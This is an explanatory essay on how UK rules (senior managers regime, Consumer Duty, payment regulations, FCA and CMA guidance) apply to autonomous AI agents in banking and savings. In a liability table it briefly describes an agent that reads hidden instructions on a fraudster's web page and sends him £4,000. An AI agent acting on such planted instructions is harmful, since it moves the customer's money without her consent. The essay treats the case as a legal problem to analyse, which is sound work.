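Banks have run systems at level 5 for years. For example, credit models that refuse applicants in seconds and trading algorithms both act within preset limits while people monitor the results. An agent differs mainly because it chooses its own steps. A credit model can only approve or refuse, whereas a savings agent might compare accounts, fill in forms, answer the new bank's questions and transfer the money, in an order nobody specified.

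Mills thinks full autonomy is unlikely to fit current rules or what the British public will accept, and he does not predict that every service will reach level 5.

### Where the rules come under strain

Mills assessed five sets of rules at each level. The table condenses his findings.

| Rules | Work well | Harder to apply | Under pressure or worse | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers regime | Levels 1–3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Managers may be unable to show that they are in control |
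| Consumer Duty | Levels 1–3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Customers may not understand what they have agreed to |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Levels 4–5 | Personal recommendations may escape the rules on advice |
| Regulatory perimeter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3–5 | Firms that need no authorisation may steer people's decisions |
| Operational resilience | None | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | One supplier's failure may stop many firms at once |

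The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need the FCA's authorisation from those that do not. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep important services running. The operational resilience rules come under strain even at level 1, because a bank whose staff only ask a chatbot for help still depends on the company that runs the chatbot.

Mills thinks it remains clear at level 5 who is accountable under the senior managers regime, but that the accountable person will find it hard to show "meaningful human control". Suppose a bank's agent makes 8,000 transfers a week for savers. The senior manager's Statement of Responsibilities makes clear that she is accountable for the agent, and she can point to the £15,000 transfer limit, the test results and the weekly reports. But she would struggle to prove that these make the transfers good for customers, since a limit on the amount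 does not stop the agent from choosing an unsuitable account.

No firm told Mills that this model of accountability should change. UK Finance earlier objected to a dedicated senior manager for AI because firms have different structures. That is a fair reason not to impose one job title on them all, but a bank that relies on its existing structure still has to decide which executive is responsible for the whole sequence when an agent reads a complaint, corrects the customer's record and pays a refund, which involves three departments. Mills also thinks personal liability could be useful if firms race to adopt AI, because an executive cannot treat a ban as a cost of growing quickly, as a company may treat fines.

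Mills's levels are judgements and only a rough guide to how hard a system is to control. The invented lender's credit model ran at level 5, yet a simple chart of refusals would have shown the lender's director that something was wrong. Control depends more on how many different things a system can do, and whether anyone can undo them, than on its level. Mills accepts much of this when he says firms are likely to automate routine, easily reversed tasks first and keep stronger controls on the rest.

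### The argument that nobody is fairly to blame

Mills explains the strain at levels 4 and 5 by citing *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. The idea of a responsibility gap is older than that paper. It starts from the ordinary belief that people deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and done something to prevent it.

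Suppose a bank's savings agent moves £9,000 of a self-employed plumber's money into an account with a 90-day notice period because it pays more interest. He had set the money aside for his tax bill, and he has to borrow to pay on time. The company that developed the underlying model knew nothing about his savings. The bank's engineers limited the amount the agent could move but did not expect it to choose that kind of account. The product manager had approved the agent after tests in which no customer had a bill due, and the senior manager saw only a weekly summary. An employee who had moved the money without asking the plumber when he needed it would deserve blame. Everyone involved with the agent had some knowledge and some control, but arguably nobody had enough of both to deserve the same blame.

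Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in culpability and describe three others. A gap in moral accountability exists if nobody involved can explain to the plumber why it happened. A gap in public accountability exists when public bodies cannot account to citizens for what their systems do, and a bank that cannot explain its agent to the FCA is in a similar position. A gap in active responsibility arises earlier, when the people who build and run a system do not consider it their job to prevent harm.

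The two philosophers argue that these responsibility gaps are real but not inevitable. They propose designing the AI system together with the organisation around it, so that the whole responds to human reasons and people can still answer for it.

UK rules already address some of this. The senior managers regime makes a named person responsible for preventing harm, and data protection law may entitle the plumber to an explanation if the transfer was a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. Culpability is harder to settle, because a regulator's decision to hold someone responsible does not by itself make it fair to blame them.

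### How far delegating to an agent resembles delegating to staff

Senior managers have always been responsible for thousands of acts they never saw. A head of claims with 400 handlers, each settling 25 claims a day, is responsible for 10,000 decisions a day and may read five of them. If a handler wrongly rejects a claim, the FCA will look at how the manager trained the handlers, what targets she set and whether she acted on complaints, rather than treat the rejection as her own act. The same legal test, whether the manager took reasonable steps, applies when an AI agent makes the decisions. The FCA could therefore find that the bank's senior manager launched the savings agent without proper testing, even if nobody foresaw the plumber's tax bill. That finding would be quite likely, because a competent bank knows that people sometimes need their savings.

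This reply answers much of the objection, but an agent differs from a large staff because it can repeat the same mistake in every similar case, whereas four hundred handlers make different ones. A handler who misreads a policy term harms at most 25 customers a day, while an agent that misreads it harms everyone whose claim depends on that term.

Random sampling is more likely to find mistakes that an agent repeats than those of one human handler. If an agent gets one claim in ten wrong, a random sample of 30 claims has a 96 per cent chance of including a mistake. If one of 400 handlers gets every claim wrong, a sample of the same size has about a 7 per cent chance of including any of that handler's claims.

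Managers also know from experience how people behave. Most employees asked to find a saver the best rate would ask when she needs the money. A well-designed agent may ask too, but the manager has to test whether it does. An agent also does not risk dismissal or a breach of the conduct rules if it is careless.

A supplier's update can slightly change how an AI agent handles every case overnight. Delegation to staff has no real parallel, because 400 handlers would not all change their habits at once. Mills warns that some models may in future keep learning after a firm has introduced them, which would make the change continuous. A manager who does not repeat the bank's tests after each change is relying on results from an earlier version of the system.

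In other ways an agent is easier to supervise than a human handler. When a handler explains a decision, the manager has to judge whether the explanation is honest. She can rerun an agent on the same case with one fact changed and see whether the result changes. She can also keep a complete record of what it did.

The reply therefore settles who answers to the regulator. It also settles whether blaming the manager is fair, but only if she had roughly as much information about the agent, and power over it, as she would have had with staff. A manager who launched an agent without records or a way to stop it deserves blame for delegating to it at all. Some harms will still occur that careful testing would not have revealed, just as an employee trusted for 20 years can turn out to be a thief. In those cases, the bank can compensate the customer even if nobody was to blame.

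### What the FCA has done since July

Mills's third recommendation was that the FCA should track how far firms had moved towards more autonomous AI, clarify how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply, and adapt its frameworks. Firms would have to show that their controls work in live use, because validating a model before launch cannot reveal how a system will behave after it changes. The FCA would use evidence from supervision to decide whether the rules needed to change.

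Mills sensibly says that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could give firms more confidence to use autonomous systems, but doesn't suggest what that guidance should contain, which is the hardest part. The Treasury Committee asked for much the same clarification six months earlier. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said the recommendations built on work the regulator was already doing, according to ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*.

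The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in October. In *Our approach to Agentic AI*, on 24 November, the FCA then dealt with agents directly. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, gives a detailed account of what it expects. Firms should be able to show that they understand, for any agent they build or buy:

- how much autonomy it has;
- what risks it creates; and
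- what controls they need to manage those risks, both in real time and under stress.

The reference to stress matters for savings. Suppose a rumour spreads that a small bank is in trouble, and agents working for 30,000 savers all try to withdraw money within ten minutes. Each transfer might be reasonable for the customer, but together they could cause the failure the agents were trying to avoid. Mills raises a milder scenario, in which agents change how banks price savings by constantly moving money in search of better rates. A senior manager whose bank supplies such an agent ought to know what it would do in a panic and have a way to slow it down.

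The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. A bank needs to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The bank should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities it would take on by doing so.

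Whether a technology provider or social media platform needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, and a company cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. The FCA lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation, and says it will intervene against unauthorised services if necessary. Providers should reassess their products as they add features, since an update could turn a tool that explains loans into one that arranges them. The FCA also wants AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their financial information and to support them with safeguards in the product.

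Professional Adviser quotes the FCA as saying that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". The FCA's page describes what a manager should know about an agent more clearly than the regulator had before, but it does not specify how much testing is enough. It creates no new duties for senior managers and does not change that boundary, which is a matter for Parliament.

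O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported on 30 November that the FCA wanted agents to have clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA updated its page of good and poor practice the next day. It also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, which, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), will bring together technology providers, financial firms and policymakers.

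### Who authorised the payment

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on the same day as the FCA published its page. The FCA, the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had been preparing through their joint forum, the DRCF. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explained how existing law applies to personal agents. In mid-November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what its members expect of firms that sell these products.

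The word "agent" is misleading for an AI system because, in law, a human agent can make contracts that bind the person who appointed them. An AI system has no legal personality, so a court would more likely treat it as a tool the customer used than as an agent. The outcome of a dispute would then depend on what the customer consented to.

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised if the customer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in a form agreed with her bank. She can therefore consent in advance, as people do with standing orders. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The use of the right password does not necessarily prove that she authorised the payment. But she can lose the refund if she was grossly negligent with her security details, and a bank might argue that giving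 her password to an unknown app was grossly negligent.

Suppose a customer allows her agent to move up to £15,000, but only between savings accounts in her own name. The table shows how three mistakes might turn out.

| What the agent does | Whether she consented | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the money in a 90-day account, so she misses a bill | Yes, because the transfer was within her limits | She does, unless the agent's provider broke a duty to her |
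| Moves £19,000 | Not to the full amount, but the bank may have had no way of knowing | The bank if it had agreed to the limit; otherwise they will probably argue about it |
| Reads hidden instructions on a fraudster's web page and sends him £4,000 | Probably not, because she allowed transfers only to herself | The bank, unless it can show that she was grossly negligent or had agreed to treat the agent's instructions as hers |

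The rules that require banks to reimburse victims of many payment scams also fit the fraud case poorly, because they are for people whom a fraudster has tricked into sending money. Here the fraudster tricked the software, and the customer may not have known about the payment until after it was sent.

Mills says existing payment frameworks assume that a human approves each transaction. He wants customers to be able to give agents mandates that have a defined scope, that the customer can withdraw at any time, and that firms can verify. Payment companies are developing tokens that identify an agent, along with spending controls and records of what the customer agreed to. If the bank could read the £15,000 limit, its systems could block a transfer of £19,000. Mills prefers to develop common standards through open finance, a wider project for sharing customers' financial data, but admits that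 open finance may take longer to mature than the agents.

Even a clear mandate may not prove that a customer understood it. A level 5 agent could make thousands of small decisions over several years, and Mills doubts that consent given once at the start can cover them all. A customer who allowed an agent to "find better rates" in January may have forgotten doing so by October, when she is saving for a house deposit. The agent's provider could ask her to renew the mandate every six months, or whenever the agent wants to use a new kind of account.

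In consumer guidance summarised by Business Quarter, the FCA suggests that customers either approve each transaction or set limits in advance. Approving each one is safer at first, but a customer who receives 20 requests a week may soon tap "yes" without reading them, as hurried reviewers in banks do.

### When the agent's provider is unregulated

Whether a provider needs authorisation can depend on small differences in what its agent does. Recommending an ordinary savings account is not regulated advice, but recommending a particular investment to someone usually is. A company whose agent instructs a customer's bank to make a payment may be providing a payment service. It is less clear whether the company is providing one if the agent only types the customer's saved card details into a shop's website.

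Who pays for an unauthorised payment depends on whether the provider that initiated it is regulated. If a customer uses an authorised payment initiation service, which tells her bank to make payments for her, the bank must refund the unauthorised payment first and can then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. If the provider is unregulated, the bank has no such right under the payment rules and might have to sue. It therefore has a reason to resist the refund or to refuse all payments from agents. Refusing them would protect some customers, but it would also let a bank shut out rival agents in favour of its own.

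The customer cannot normally take an unregulated provider to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the agent put her money in the wrong account, the bank was not at fault for following an authorised instruction, so her claim is against the provider under general consumer law. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to provide services with reasonable care and skill. She would have to use records held by the provider to show what the agent did and why the provider had failed to meet that standard, and she might have to go to court over a few hundred pounds.

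She may have a stronger claim if the provider was arranging loans or giving investment advice without the authorisation it needed. Under section 26 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, such an agreement is generally unenforceable against the customer, who can recover what she paid and compensation for resulting losses. But she would first have to show that the provider's activities required authorisation, which can be difficult even for lawyers.

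The CMA can act where individual customers cannot. In a statement on the launch of Muse, the CMA (2026) said a supplier's terms must be fair and "should not contain surprises" about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after several weeks of talks with the regulator, which did not publish details of the changes and is still talking to the company. The CMA also expects suppliers to let people easily control what an agent can access and how much it can do on its own. These protections are useful, but the CMA enforces consumer law for consumers as a whole and does not decide whether a particular saver should get her £600 back.

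Mills recommended that the FCA review the use of general-purpose AI tools outside the perimeter within three to six months, which would mean by January 2027. He also suggested that the FCA ask the government for new powers, including the power to enforce consumer law directly. Regulated firms argue for change by pointing out that they must follow rules on advice and promotions, while an AI platform can have similar influence without following those rules. The firms have a commercial interest in this argument, but they are right that an AI platform can influence customers who don't have the protection of those rules.

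A good argument against bringing every chatbot that discusses money into the FCA's remit is that providers might stop answering questions if they needed authorisation to do so. Only about 9 per cent of consumers use traditional financial advice, and for many of the rest a free tool that explains pensions is better than no help.

The argument is much weaker for an agent that can spend a customer's money. Parliament could leave the rules for information-only tools unchanged and extend the refund rule for payment initiation services to any business whose agent makes payments. The bank would refund an unauthorised payment and recover the money from the provider if the agent had exceeded its mandate. The final cost would then fall on the company best able to keep the agent within its limits. The refund rule would not cover bad choices within the mandate, such as the 90-day account, so customers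 would also need access to the ombudsman for those. Small developers might find the liability or the insurance too expensive, which could leave the market to companies the size of Meta.
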